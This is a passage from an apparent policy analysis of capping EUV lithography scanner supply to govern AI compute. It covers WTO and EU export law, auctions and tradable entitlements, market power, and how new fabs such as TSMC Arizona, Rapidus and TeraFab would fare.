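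Chips still seem the better opening offer, because the other parties could withdraw that offer if China cheated. If the parties later added scanners, they should first require several years of successful inspections. A cap without China could start at zero, but it would need a review clause in case China began producing EUV machines in quantity.

### Country caps and bloc quotas for AI chips

The United States tried national caps on AI chips in January 2025. Its AI diffusion rule placed no cap on 18 allies and partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Most other countries were each limited to 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. China and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely barred from getting the chips.

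The rule counted a chip against the cap of the country where the buyer installed it, but a company whose parent was headquartered in a restricted country faced restrictions wherever it built. Approved cloud companies could exceed the country caps but had their own limits. An approved American company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one capped country.

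Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18. Poland and others objected, and the European Commission worried that the rule would split the single market. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

One government had written the rule, so its successor could withdraw it without other countries' agreement. An international cap would be harder to cancel that quickly. But the objections to ranking countries would remain, and they would be stronger if a formula gave some allies no scanners. Treating the EU as one party would avoid repeating the split between its members, although Germany and Ireland would have to agree on how to share its quota.

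*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would apply quotas to producers instead of buyers. Parties such as the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could assign chip-production quotas to their domestic manufacturers, coordinated by a treaty or a "Chip Producers Alliance". Manufacturers would need a licence to produce above a set threshold and would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof record. Governments could adjust the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. Manufacturers that broke the rules could lose their licences or their access to lithography machines.

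The plan is modeled on both OPEC and the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which estimates the legitimate need for controlled drugs and sets yearly production quotas for companies under its authority. Nobody has that authority over the United States or Taiwan, so the five parties would have to bargain as OPEC's members do. The plan gives no formula for dividing production among them. It also does not say whether TSMC's Arizona fab would count as a domestic manufacturer in the United States, and its list of examples leaves out China.

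The same five quotas would be easier to enforce if they applied to scanners instead of chips, because inspectors would check deliveries rather than every batch of wafers. But scanner quotas would be less flexible. Governments can cut a chip quota within months if a risk appears, while cutting a scanner quota only reduces future deliveries.

### Export quotas under world trade rules

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibits most limits on the quantity of exports, including limits imposed through licences. It allows temporary measures against critical shortages of essential products, but this exception would fit badly here because the cap would create the shortage. A ceiling on ASML's total production would be easier to defend than a ceiling on exports, since it would also apply to fabs in Europe. But national quotas would still limit how many machines could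 be exported to each country.

Article XIII requires countries that set import or export quotas to treat their trading partners alike. Each country's share should be as close as possible to what it would have received without the restriction. In the invented case, the requests are a rough guide to those amounts, and dividing the cap in proportion to them would give X 19.1 units, Y 13.6, Z 24.5 and W 2.7. Equal shares or shares based on population would be much harder to justify under the article, unless the countries concerned had agreed to them.

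In 2014 China lost a WTO case over its export quotas on rare earths, which it had defended as conservation. The judges found that the quotas were not designed to conserve the minerals and were not matched by even-handed restrictions on Chinese users. A scanner cap should therefore restrict European fabs as strictly as foreign ones.

Article XXI allows exceptions for essential security interests, including trade that supplies a military and measures taken in war or another "emergency in international relations". These exceptions could support giving China a quota of zero, but refusing a scanner to South Korea would be harder to justify on the same grounds. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed, so a government cannot settle the matter just by invoking security. A general fear of advanced AI might not qualify. A binding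 decision of the UN Security Council would be a stronger justification under the same article, but China and the United States can each veto one.

Parties to the cap could promise not to bring WTO cases against each other. A country outside the cap could still sue the EU, which handles WTO disputes over Dutch exports. The WTO's appeals body has had no judges since 2020, so a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing. But the EU and China have joined an interim arrangement that replaces the appeals body in disputes between them, so the EU could not easily block a ruling in a case brought by China.

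### Dutch and EU licences

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation requires a licence to export listed goods that have both civilian and military uses, including EUV scanners. National authorities issue the licences, so ASML applies to the Dutch government. CSIS notes that the EU has no central enforcement agency comparable to the US one.

CSIS also states that the Netherlands cannot control goods that are not on the common control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries. That appears to be wrong, because in September 2023 the Dutch government began to require licences for immersion DUV machines that were not on the list. It used a clause of the EU regulation that allows national controls for public security. This matters little for EUV scanners, which are already on the list, but it would matter if states wanted to extend a cap to DUV.

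Authorities could use the licensing system to refuse the export of a scanner that exceeded a country's quota. The regulation requires them to take international commitments into account, so a ratified agreement on a cap would give them a reason to refuse. But licences normally last no more than two years, and the wait for some scanners is longer, so ASML would need an assurance from the government before it accepted an order.

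Individual licences are also required for only some of the buyers. A general EU authorisation lets companies export most listed goods to a few countries, including the United States and Japan, without applying for each shipment. Taiwan and South Korea are not among them. If the Netherlands enforced the cap only through individual licences, it would limit deliveries to the two countries with the most scanners but not deliveries to Arizona. To cap those as well, the EU would have to remove EUV scanners from the general authorisation or add a condition that each delivery use up an entitlement.

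Deliveries within the EU are a larger gap. ASML does not need an export licence to send a scanner to Intel's fab in Ireland, and EU treaties restrict the Dutch government's power to limit sales to other member states. Public security is a possible exception, but a new EU law would be a safer basis for a cap that counts scanners in Ireland and Germany as well as Taiwan.

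## Quotas for firms, auctions and trading

Under state quotas, each government still has to choose among the chipmakers on its territory. An agreement could instead give every chipmaker its own share of the cap, called a firm quota, to use wherever it builds. Nobody would then have to decide whether a TSMC scanner in Arizona counts toward the American or the Taiwanese quota. ASML already records orders by customer, so inspectors could check deliveries against its order book.

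In exchange for this simplicity, governments would give up control over where scanners are installed. With a firm quota of 30, A could put every scanner in X, and Y would get none for its subsidies. Treaties also bind states, not companies, so in practice Dutch officials would have to check each delivery against a list of firms. Someone would have to revise the list whenever chipmakers merged, split or built a fab together. Intel has joined TeraFab, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, and it is not obvious whether scanners for a joint project should count against Intel's quota. Dividing them among the partners' quotas in proportion to their stakes would be a workable rule.

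### Splitting the cap between logic and memory

Firm quotas also fix the balance between logic and memory production, because only Samsung, among the five large buyers, makes both with EUV. That balance matters a great deal for AI, because an AI processor is unfinished without high-bandwidth memory, and logic sits idle while it waits for data.

In Patel's estimate for a gigawatt of AI chips, the logic is a year's work for about 2.1 scanners and the memory for about 1.3. (A memory wafer takes only four or five EUV exposures, but a gigawatt needs nearly three times as many memory wafers as logic ones.) If new scanners printed nothing but AI chips, then each year they could supply

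gigawatts = the smaller of (logic scanners / 2.1) and (memory scanners / 1.3)

| Logic scanners / memory scanners | Gigawatts of logic | Gigawatts of memory | Gigawatts of finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 / 12 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 37 / 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 24 / 36 | 11 | 28 | 11 |

A good split of the 60 scanners between logic and memory supports twice as many AI chips as a bad one. Chipmakers could not correct a bad split quickly. Patel says nobody can quickly turn a logic fab into a memory fab, or the reverse, because the two need different sets of deposition and etching machines.

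Phones, laptops and other consumer devices still take more than half of the memory on the market, by Patel's account, and AI companies can outbid device makers for some of it. But high-bandwidth memory uses about four times as much wafer area per byte as ordinary memory, so consumers would have to give up roughly four gigabytes for every one that AI gained.

If states set aside 37 units for logic and 23 for memory, the split would soon be out of date. Memory makers plan to stack their cells vertically around the end of the decade, and Patel expects each EUV exposure to yield far more memory once they do. The memory share would then be much too large. It seems better to keep one pool and let chipmakers bid for units or trade them, since a shortage of memory raises what a memory maker will pay for a unit.

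Deliberately giving memory makers too few scanners would be a wasteful way for a government to limit AI. A cap of 31 scanners, split well, would hold new AI chips to the same 9 gigawatts as the 48/12 split and save chipmakers the $5.8 billion cost of 29 more machines.

### How a uniform-price auction works

In a uniform-price auction, each bidder states how many units it wants and at what price. The auctioneer fills the highest bids first until the units run out, and every winner pays the price of the lowest winning bid. The EU sells carbon allowances this way.

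In the invented case, each bid is the most a chipmaker would pay in total for a scanner, including ASML's list price of $200 million.

| Bid ($ million) | Firm | Units wanted | Units won | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 450 | B | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| 400 | C | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| 350 | A | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 320 | D | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| 300 | B | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 280 | E | 5 | 0 | 60 |
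| 250 | C | 5 | 0 | 60 |

The auction clears at $350 million. A gets 35 scanners, B 10 and C 15, while D and E get none. For each scanner the winner pays $200 million to ASML and $150 million to the auctioneer, so an entitlement is worth $150 million. The scarcity rent is

(350 − 200) × 60 = $9,000 million, or $9 billion

The single price makes bidding simpler. A can offer $500 million for its most valuable 25 units knowing that it will probably pay less. If winners paid their own bids, A would try to guess the lowest price that would still win, and a firm that guessed too low could miss out on scanners it valued more than any other bidder did.

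An auction can also improve the balance between logic and memory. Suppose A, D and E make logic, C makes memory and B divides its scanners equally between the two. Free allocation by installed base would put 16.5 new scanners into memory, enough for about 13 gigawatts of AI chips. The auction would put 20 into memory, enough for about 15 gigawatts. A more efficient rule allows more AI chips under the same cap, which is a problem if the policy is meant to slow AI. States should therefore choose the allocation rule before they set the size of the cap.

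The main objection to an auction is that it favours the firms that earn the most from a scanner, currently suppliers of AI chips. Makers of phone and laptop processors would tend to lose, as would newcomers. A government could help its own firm by adding to its bids. W could raise each of E's five bids from $280 million to just over $350 million, at a total cost of about $350 million, and E would get all its scanners. But if Y did the same for D, the two firms would be bidding for 15 scanners when only ten were available at that price, and the two governments would be bidding against each other. The rules would need to limit subsidised bids.

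### Who collects the $9 billion

ASML could collect all of it by raising its price to $350 million, and then nobody would pay anything for an entitlement. The cap would cost ASML $10 billion in sales on the 50 scanners it could not deliver. If about half of the list price is gross profit, ASML would lose $5 billion of profit on those machines and gain $9 billion from the higher price on the other 60, leaving it $4 billion better off than if it had sold all 110 at list price. For scale, Evertiq reports that ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

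That would be a strange outcome for a limit on ASML's output. It would also give ASML, the company whose advice governments most need, a financial interest in a tight cap. ASML might limit its price increases. Patel calls it one of the most generous companies in the world because it has never raised the price of a scanner by more than the machine improved. But he also expects scanners to cost $400 million by 2028, up from $150 million for early models, so improvement alone can justify large increases. To direct the rent elsewhere, states would have to tie ASML's prices to pre-cap levels, with an allowance for inflation and measured gains in speed.

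If ASML's price were held down and entitlements were free, chipmakers would keep the gains from scarcity. Under an auction, that money would go to governments, but the agreement would still have to say which ones. If each state auctioned a quota based on installed base, X would take in about $4.3 billion, Z $3.6 billion, Y $1.1 billion and W nothing. The Dutch government could reasonably ask for a share too, since it would do most of the enforcement.

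The remaining candidate is a treaty fund. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has a regular budget of less than half a billion euros a year, so $9 billion would pay for inspections many times over. The rest could compensate countries that lost planned fabs. But a fund financed by scarcity rent would have a financial interest in the size of the cap. In the invented case, the auction would also clear at $350 million under a cap of 70, and would raise $10.5 billion. That is $1.5 billion more for the fund, which would give its managers a reason to favour the looser cap.

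### Whether trading makes the starting shares irrelevant

Suppose states give entitlements away by installed base and let chipmakers trade them at $150 million each.

| Firm | Free entitlements | Bought or sold | Scanners in the end | Money from trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | buys 5 | 35 | −$750 million |
| B | 15 | sells 5 | 10 | +$750 million |
| C | 9 | buys 6 | 15 | −$900 million |
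| D | 6 | sells 6 | 0 | +$900 million |
| E | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Every firm ends up with the same number of scanners as in the auction, and only the distribution of money differs. Resources' *Economics and Politics in California* traces this result to a 1972 article by the economist David Montgomery. Hahn and Stavins (2012), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call it the independence property and explain its political appeal. A government can set the cap, then let legislators hand out allowances to win support, without raising the total cost or weakening the cap.

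If the property held for scanners, negotiators could win over opponents by giving them entitlements, and trading would still move the machines to where they were worth most. But Hahn and Stavins also identify conditions under which it fails, including costly trading, market power, uncertainty, allocations that depend on what firms do later, firms that don't minimise their costs, and rules that treat some firms differently from others.

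Several of those conditions apply here. Thousands of companies trade carbon allowances at a public price, whereas five chipmakers would have to negotiate each sale with a rival or a supplier. D values its six entitlements at $120 million each, so it would gain only $180 million by selling them at $150 million each. The sale would leave Y's home chipmaker without a new machine for a year, and Y's government might well forbid it. B would gain $250 million by selling five entitlements to A, but it would do better to keep them if A used the extra scanners to take more than $250 million of profit from B's logic business.

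Research on carbon markets also gives some reason for doubt. *Allocation of CO2 Emissions Allowances in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Cap-and-Trade Program* cites earlier findings that the way governments first distribute allowances can substantially change a policy's cost to society and who wins and loses.

Failed trades would do limited damage in the invented case. If nobody traded, the 60 scanners would be worth $730 million less to their users than after the auction, which is a twelfth of the $9 billion distributed through the starting shares. Trading is worth allowing, but governments should choose the starting shares on the assumption that most firms will use what they receive rather than trade it.

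### When one buyer can move the price

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a market in which one firm is large enough to influence the price of a permit. In terms of scanners, let q₀ be the firm's free entitlements, q the number it ends up with, P(q) the market price and V(q) the value of q entitlements to the firm. The firm chooses q to maximise

V(q) − P(q) × (q − q₀)

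It therefore stops buying or selling at the point where

V′(q) − P(q) = P′(q) × (q − q₀)

V′(q) is the value of one more entitlement, and P′(q) is how much the price rises when the firm takes one more. A large buyer stops buying while another entitlement is still worth more to it than the price, because buying one more would raise the price of all the others it buys. A large seller keeps too many because selling more would lower the price it receives for all those it sells. The distortion disappears only if the firm starts with exactly what it needs. So when a firm is dominant, the starting shares affect who ends up with the scanners.

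An auction is the extreme case, since every bidder starts with nothing. Suppose A can guess the other bids and asks for only 24 scanners. The auctioneer fills the bids of B, C and D down to $320 million and has one scanner left, which goes to B at $300 million. Everyone now pays $300 million per scanner. A gets 11 fewer scanners, but ten of those were worth no more to it than the earlier price. Its gain, the value of its scanners minus what it pays, rises from $3.75 billion to $4.8 billion. Public revenue falls from $9 billion to $6 billion.

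If A starts with 30 free entitlements, it has much less to gain from this trick. Buying four more instead of five could lower the price of an entitlement from $150 million to $120 million and leave A $120 million better off. Free allocation close to a firm's needs reduces manipulation, as Hahn's model implies, but giving all 60 entitlements away costs the public $9 billion, three times what it loses to A's low bid in the auction. A reserve price, below which the auctioneer would not sell, is a cheaper remedy.

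A large firm may also buy more entitlements than it can use, to keep a rival from expanding. If A and D both make logic chips, A has a reason to buy D's six entitlements even if it has no clean room ready. That purchase would look the same to an outsider as the efficient trade in the table.

### What happened to fishing quotas

Tradable fishing quotas resemble scanner entitlements more closely than carbon allowances do. A government limits the total catch, gives each boat owner a share based on past catches, and lets owners sell their shares. Ownership has tended to become more concentrated.

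Alaska introduced individual quotas for halibut in 1995. Before that, so many boats raced for the fish that the season lasted only a few days. The season then grew to about eight months, which made fishing safer. The number of boats fell by around two-thirds over the following years, and many small coastal villages lost most of their quota as owners sold it or moved away. On the US Atlantic coast, the surf clam fleet roughly halved within a few years after quota trading began in 1990. Iceland bars any company from holding more than 12 percent of the national quota, yet its ten largest fishing companies together hold more than half.

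Much of this was a gain for the fisheries, because fewer boats could land the same catch at lower cost, but the chip industry has no such surplus of producers. If the invented auction had the same result every year for ten years, D's share of the world's scanners would fall from 10 percent to 4 percent, while A's would rise from 50 to 55. Unlike a fisherman who has sold out, D would keep its 40 old machines, but it would struggle to keep up with newer chips.

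Iceland's experience with fishing quotas is another reason to let scanner entitlements expire each year. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Iceland had discriminated against two fishermen who had to buy or rent quota from the original holders. The committee objected mainly to the permanence of the holders' privilege.

### Share ceilings, forfeiture and resale

A ceiling on the share of the cap that one firm may acquire would slow this kind of concentration. If the ceiling were half the cap, A could take 30 units in the auction, D would get the other five, and the price would fall to $320 million. The total value of the scanners, measured by the bids, would fall by only $150 million. With a ceiling of 35 percent, it would fall by $1.1 billion, because A could not buy even all the scanners for which it bid $500 million.

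The US Treasury limits each bidder to 35 percent of the debt sold at an auction. In 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers admitted that it had evaded the limit by bidding in its customers' names. A ceiling on scanners would need to cover subsidiaries, joint ventures and anyone bidding on another firm's behalf. It should also count second-hand scanners, or a firm at its limit could keep growing by buying them from a weaker rival.

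**Hoarding** would be tempting if anyone could hold entitlements. Patel suggested that an investor could offer ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten EUV scanners in two years, wait for chipmakers to realise they were short, and sell the right at a profit. Patel doubted that ASML would agree, but under a cap with free resale the investor would not need its agreement. An investor who bought ten entitlements at $100 million each and sold them at $150 million each would make a profit of $500 million without producing any chips. Only chipmakers with a fab running or under construction should be able to hold entitlements.

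**Forfeiture** would discourage chipmakers from holding entitlements without using them. For scanners due in 2030, states might issue entitlements in 2028 and give each holder six months to place an order with ASML. After that, unused entitlements would go to other firms. As with an updated baseline, firms might then take machines they don't need. EU rules normally require an airline to use an airport slot 80 percent of the time or lose it. In the winter of 2021–22, Lufthansa said it would have to run about 18,000 unnecessary flights to keep its slots, even though the EU had temporarily lowered the threshold. Refunding most of the auction price for early returns would encourage firms to give up entitlements they don't need. A firm should also lose future entitlements if a delivered scanner is not running within a year, unless it can show a good reason.

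**Resale limits** have to leave sellers some profit. Public anger would be understandable if D received six entitlements free and sold them for $900 million, and states might want to tax the sale. But D values each entitlement at $120 million, so any tax above 20 percent of the $150 million price would stop it from selling. B would stop selling at 33 percent. A ban on resale above cost would end trading in free entitlements. A small levy would let trading continue, and requiring all sales to go through a public exchange would show regulators who was buying.

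Competition law would still apply. Chipmakers that agreed on their bids, or took turns to hold back, would be running a cartel under both EU and US law. Memory makers deserve particular attention because Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix), Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States between 2004 and 2006 to fixing memory prices, and agreed to pay about $730 million in fines. Micron avoided a fine by cooperating. A yearly meeting to trade entitlements would give some of the same companies a legitimate reason to discuss each other's expansion plans, so the exchange should keep bids sealed and publish results only after the sale.

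### Choosing buyers by their conduct

None of these rules depends on what a buyer intends to do with its scanners. Some commentators think intended use should be considered first. In *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, Yglesias (2022) saw ASML as a possible key to regulating AI. Under Maheshwari and Barten's test, a buyer must respect the rule of law, and its AI work must be safe, peaceful, sustainable and under democratic control.

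Their test fits AI developers better than chipmakers. TSMC makes processors for the companies that train the largest models but does not compete with them. TeraFab would fit the test better, because Elon Musk's companies also develop AI. A proposal that has circulated online tries to cover chipmakers by holding them responsible for who their customers are. The EU would allow ASML to service only "compliant" fabs, meaning those whose chips go only to AI companies that follow the rules.

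Enforcing this through service would make it much stronger than a test for new buyers, because in the invented case it would reach all 400 scanners already in place as well as the 60 new ones. But TSMC sells processors to Nvidia, which go into servers that a cloud company rents out, so TSMC cannot know who will train what on its chips, and someone would have to track them after sale.

Van Gerven considers Maheshwari and Barten's concerns justified but replies that "only international agreements can put meaningful guardrails on AI". His objection seems right for a test imposed by Europe alone. The EU would first have to reach an agreement with the Dutch government, which issues ASML's export licences. The United States could then retaliate by withholding the American-made light sources that ASML uses.

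The summer of 2026 showed how such a dispute might go. In June the US government ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to cut off users abroad from its most advanced models. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) reports that the restriction lasted nearly three weeks. In response, *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (Boekestijn, 2026) proposed refusing ASML machines to the United States unless Europe got access to advanced American models, and talking to China if that failed. This condition concerns reciprocity more than safety, and it aims to get more AI into Europe. Once one government made sales depend on conduct, others would probably add conditions with different aims.

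A broad test of whether a buyer is "democratically controlled" could also easily turn into an argument about whether people like its owner. When Musk appeared at an ASML technology event in 2026, some employees objected on internal discussion boards, and *Elon Musk cancelen is van de zotte*, published in Wynia's Week, attacked them for it.

Another problem is that excluding a buyer does little economic harm only when the buyer is small. In the invented case, excluding E changes nothing in the auction, because E wins no scanners anyway. Excluding A would let B, C, D and E take all 60 units at $280 million each, and the scanners would be worth $5.4 billion less in total, judging by the firms' bids. The firm with half the world's EUV scanners would get no new ones. Governments would hesitate to exclude TSMC whatever it had done, so a pass-or-fail test would mostly keep out newcomers.

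Conduct rules would work better as narrow conditions attached to entitlements within an international cap. The agreement could require a chipmaker to admit inspectors, report where its scanners are, and refuse forbidden transfers. Inspectors can check each of these without judging anyone's values. The penalty could also be gradual. If A held 30 free entitlements and lost three for turning inspectors away, the penalty would be $450 million, which is substantial but small enough that governments might impose it.

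## New fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany

Allocating scanners by past holdings gives little to a fab that has none yet, and governments in the United States, Japan and Germany are helping to pay for new fabs. Each new fab TSMC is building in Arizona may need about ten EUV scanners, but the fab it is building with partners in Dresden needs none.

### How many scanners one fab needs

Suppose a logic fab processes 25,000 wafers a month and each wafer takes 20 EUV exposures, Patel's figure for 3-nanometre chips. At his rate of 590,000 exposures per scanner per year, the fab needs

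25,000 × 12 × 20 = 6,000,000 exposures a year

6,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 10 scanners

Ten scanners cost about $2 billion at list price. If the fab could run current scanners at their full rated speed for 90 percent of the year, 3.3 would be enough. The number it needs is probably between 3.3 and ten, but a fab also needs spare capacity, because one with only three scanners loses a third of its output whenever a machine is down.

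Memory fabs need fewer. At five exposures per wafer, a memory fab of the same size would take about 2.5 scanners.

The fab size is a round number. TSMC says only that its Arizona site will make tens of thousands of wafers a month.

### TSMC in Arizona

| Fab | Process | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4-nanometre | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3-nanometre | Installing equipment; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
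| Third | 2-nanometre and its successor, A16 | Equipment due from September 2027; production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2-nanometre and A16 planned | Site preparation under way in July |
| Fifth | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December; no production date |

*TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) is the main source for the information on the fifth fab and the processes. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the equipment dates for the third fab. TSMC gave investors the production date for the second fab in October, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. That date is slightly earlier than the company had planned.

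The current plan also includes a sixth logic fab. At ten scanners each, the six fabs would need about 60, a full year's supply under the hypothetical cap. Later processes will probably need more exposures per wafer, so the finished site may need more than 60.

The effect of a cap on these fabs would depend heavily on when it began. The second fab started receiving equipment in late 2026 and should have most of its scanners before any agreement could take effect. The third needs its machines from late 2027. A cap starting in 2029 would mainly affect the fourth fab and those after it.

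TSMC could also equip Arizona from its own share. If it received 30 scanners a year, as A does under grandfathering, and finished an Arizona fab every 18 months, those fabs would use about seven scanners a year, leaving about 23 for its fabs elsewhere. In July, TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan.

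### Three claims in Japan

TSMC originally planned to make 6- and 7-nanometre chips, which need EUV for a few layers at most, at its second fab in Kumamoto. The fab will now use the 3-nanometre process, with production due in 2028, Focus Taiwan reports. By the calculation above, the change could raise Japan's needs by as many as ten scanners without adding a building. Quotas based on 2024 plans would not have included this increase.

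Micron, the American memory maker, is expanding in Hiroshima. In late 2025 the Japanese press reported that it planned to spend ¥1.5 trillion on a new building there to make high-bandwidth memory, with shipments from about 2028. Micron would need relatively few scanners for the building, and its installed base would already qualify it for them.

Rapidus has the strongest claim to special treatment. Toyota, Sony and six other Japanese companies founded it in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Chitose, Hokkaido. Its first EUV scanner arrived in December 2024, and it showed working transistors in July 2025. Mass production is due to begin in the 2027 fiscal year at about 6,000 wafers a month and to reach about 25,000 roughly a year later.

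The first stage would take 2.4 scanners and the second about ten. Grandfathering would not provide enough for either. If Rapidus had owned one of 400 scanners worldwide on the baseline date, an annual cap of 60 would give it 0.15 scanners a year, or one every six or seven years. TSMC could keep its Kumamoto fab supplied by sending it machines meant for Taiwan, but Rapidus has no other fab from which to divert scanners.

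### Germany's claim is to future supply

The Dresden fab belongs to the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC), in which TSMC holds 70 percent and Bosch, Infineon and NXP hold 10 percent each. The partners plan to make 40,000 wafers a month there, more than Rapidus, but on 28 to 12 nanometre processes. DUV machines can print every layer of these chips. In July, TSMC said the fab would supply chips for cars and industry.

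Germany would have had a much larger claim on EUV scanners if Intel had built the two advanced fabs it planned in Magdeburg. They were to cost €30 billion, of which the German government promised €9.9 billion. Intel postponed the project in 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. If states had set aside scanners in 2023 for every announced fab, they might have kept about 20 for Magdeburg while other chipmakers waited.

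ASML says it has recently sold no new machines of any kind in Europe, although it still earns money there from servicing and upgrading older ones. Shilov (2026), in *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026*, and DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe* both give the period as the year so far, while WinFuture's *ASML schlägt Alarm* (2026) gives it as only the last quarter. WinFuture also reports that Frank Heemskerk, an ASML vice president, blamed a lack of investment and new fabs. He suggested that governments and industry pool their demand for cloud services and data centres to create a market for European chip designers and eventually fabs.

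A cap would therefore not leave Germany short of EUV scanners today. Germany could reasonably ask for a way to get some if a company later builds an advanced fab there, but a guaranteed yearly number would be harder to justify.

### TeraFab

Elon Musk announced TeraFab in 2026 to supply chips to his companies, including Tesla, xAI and SpaceX. It has not bought scanners before, so any formula based on past purchases would give it none. It may also want more scanners than any reserve for newcomers could supply.

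Zafar (2026) reports in *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race* that ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, compared the plan's demand to that of plants making millions of wafers a month. One million wafers a month at 20 exposures each would take about 400 scanners, nearly four years of the output ASML hopes to reach in 2028. Even with every scanner running at its full rated speed, it would take more than 130. The number would be lower if many of the wafers were memory. In Reuters' *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market*, Fouquet said the plan would stretch toolmakers' capacity and may materialise.

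A reserve of six scanners a year would take more than 60 years to supply 400. States would have to limit each newcomer to one fab's worth of reserved scanners and let it bid or trade for the rest. Otherwise TeraFab could take the whole reserve every year, and Rapidus would be no better off than if there were no reserve.

It is also unclear who would run TeraFab. 张 reports that in October TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was discussing whether it could use some of TeraFab's capacity. Wei said TSMC would have to operate any fab involved. Scanners in such a fab should count against TSMC's share. If they came from a reserve for newcomers, any established chipmaker could get an outside investor to own its next fab and then operate it with reserved scanners.

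The reserve could be limited to fabs whose operator and main owners together have fewer than ten scanners. Limiting it to those with none would already exclude Rapidus, which has received its first scanner.

### What a refusal would strand

Governments have already committed large sums to these sites. The last column assumes 25,000 wafers a month for each fab that uses EUV.

| Project | Main public support | EUV scanners needed |
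|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans, plus tax credits | About 10 per fab |
| TSMC, second Kumamoto fab | Up to ¥732 billion | About 10 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | About ¥2.9 trillion planned by fiscal 2027 | About 10 |
| Micron, Hiroshima expansion | Up to ¥500 billion | 2–3 |
| ESMC, Dresden | €5 billion | None |
| Intel, Magdeburg | €9.9 billion promised, never paid | None (cancelled) |

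Refusing a scanner to a subsidized fab would not waste all of the subsidy. The United States gives a tax credit worth 35 percent of the cost of equipment for fabs that start construction by the end of 2026, which comes to $70 million on a $200 million scanner. If the scanner goes to Taiwan instead, the US Treasury keeps that money. Grants that have already paid for a building are much harder to recover.

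How much a chipmaker loses depends mainly on when it learns that it has been refused scanners. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, of which $5 billion is for the building, $2 billion for EUV scanners and $13 billion for other equipment. If the chipmaker learns of the refusal before it orders the other equipment, it has an unused building that cost $5 billion. If it learns afterwards, $18 billion of buildings and machines stand idle. It could use some of them for older processes, but the chips would sell for less.

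This is a good reason to protect fabs that are well into construction when states announce a cap, as the Montreal Protocol did for unfinished chemical plants. The third Arizona fab and the second Kumamoto fab would probably qualify. If the announcement came soon, the fifth Arizona fab would not, because TSMC has only just broken ground on it.

Some commitments are diplomatic. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion directly in the United States. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes TSMC's latest expansion to that deal. If a cap left TSMC unable to equip the new fabs, the United States might accuse Taiwan of breaking its promise. The agreement on the cap should specify that such a shortfall does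 not breach the trade deal.

Announcements are a poor measure of what a country would lose. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, most of which has yet to be spent. At the groundbreaking in December, President Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC corrected this the same day, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), because the $265 billion already included the $100 billion that Wei had mentioned at the ceremony. If scanner shares depended on announced investment, governments would have a reason to leave such errors uncorrected.

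### Four ways to treat a new fab

In the invented case, 20 of the requested scanners are for new fabs: ten for A's second building in Y, five for B in Y and five for E in W. The table shows what each new fab could get in the first year if states otherwise divided the cap of 60 by installed base.

| Treatment | A's new fab in Y | B's fab in Y | E's fab in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special claim | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
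| Free relocation within a firm's quota | Up to 10 | Up to 5 | 0 |
| Reserve of 6, split by request | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| National minimum of 5 | Part of Y's 6.9 | Part of Y's 6.9 | 5 |

If new fabs get no special claim, entitlements stay at the sites whose scanners generated them. A's ten old scanners in Y entitle it to 1.5 new ones a year, so A would wait nearly seven years to fill its second building, even if the first needed none. This rule is easy to run, but it keeps the world's scanners where they are, so governments that have spent billions to bring chipmaking home are unlikely to agree to it.

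Under free relocation, A can use its 30 entitlements wherever it likes. A could send ten scanners to Y and the other 20 to X, and B could send five of its 15 to Y. No other firm would lose anything, and no committee would have to judge which new fab was more deserving. TSMC, Samsung and Micron could all expand abroad this way.

TSMC could ship some of its used scanners from Taiwan to Arizona and install the latest models in Taiwan. Older machines can evidently be used for newer processes, since TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to support 3-nanometre production. Each scanner moved would be out of use for months while ASML's engineers took it apart and rebuilt it.

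This approach works only if the company wants to move, and its home government may also have to agree. Taiwan's government reviewed TSMC's new plan for Kumamoto before approving it, and also restricts the transfer of the newest processes. Such approvals would be harder to get under a cap. Free relocation also does not help E.

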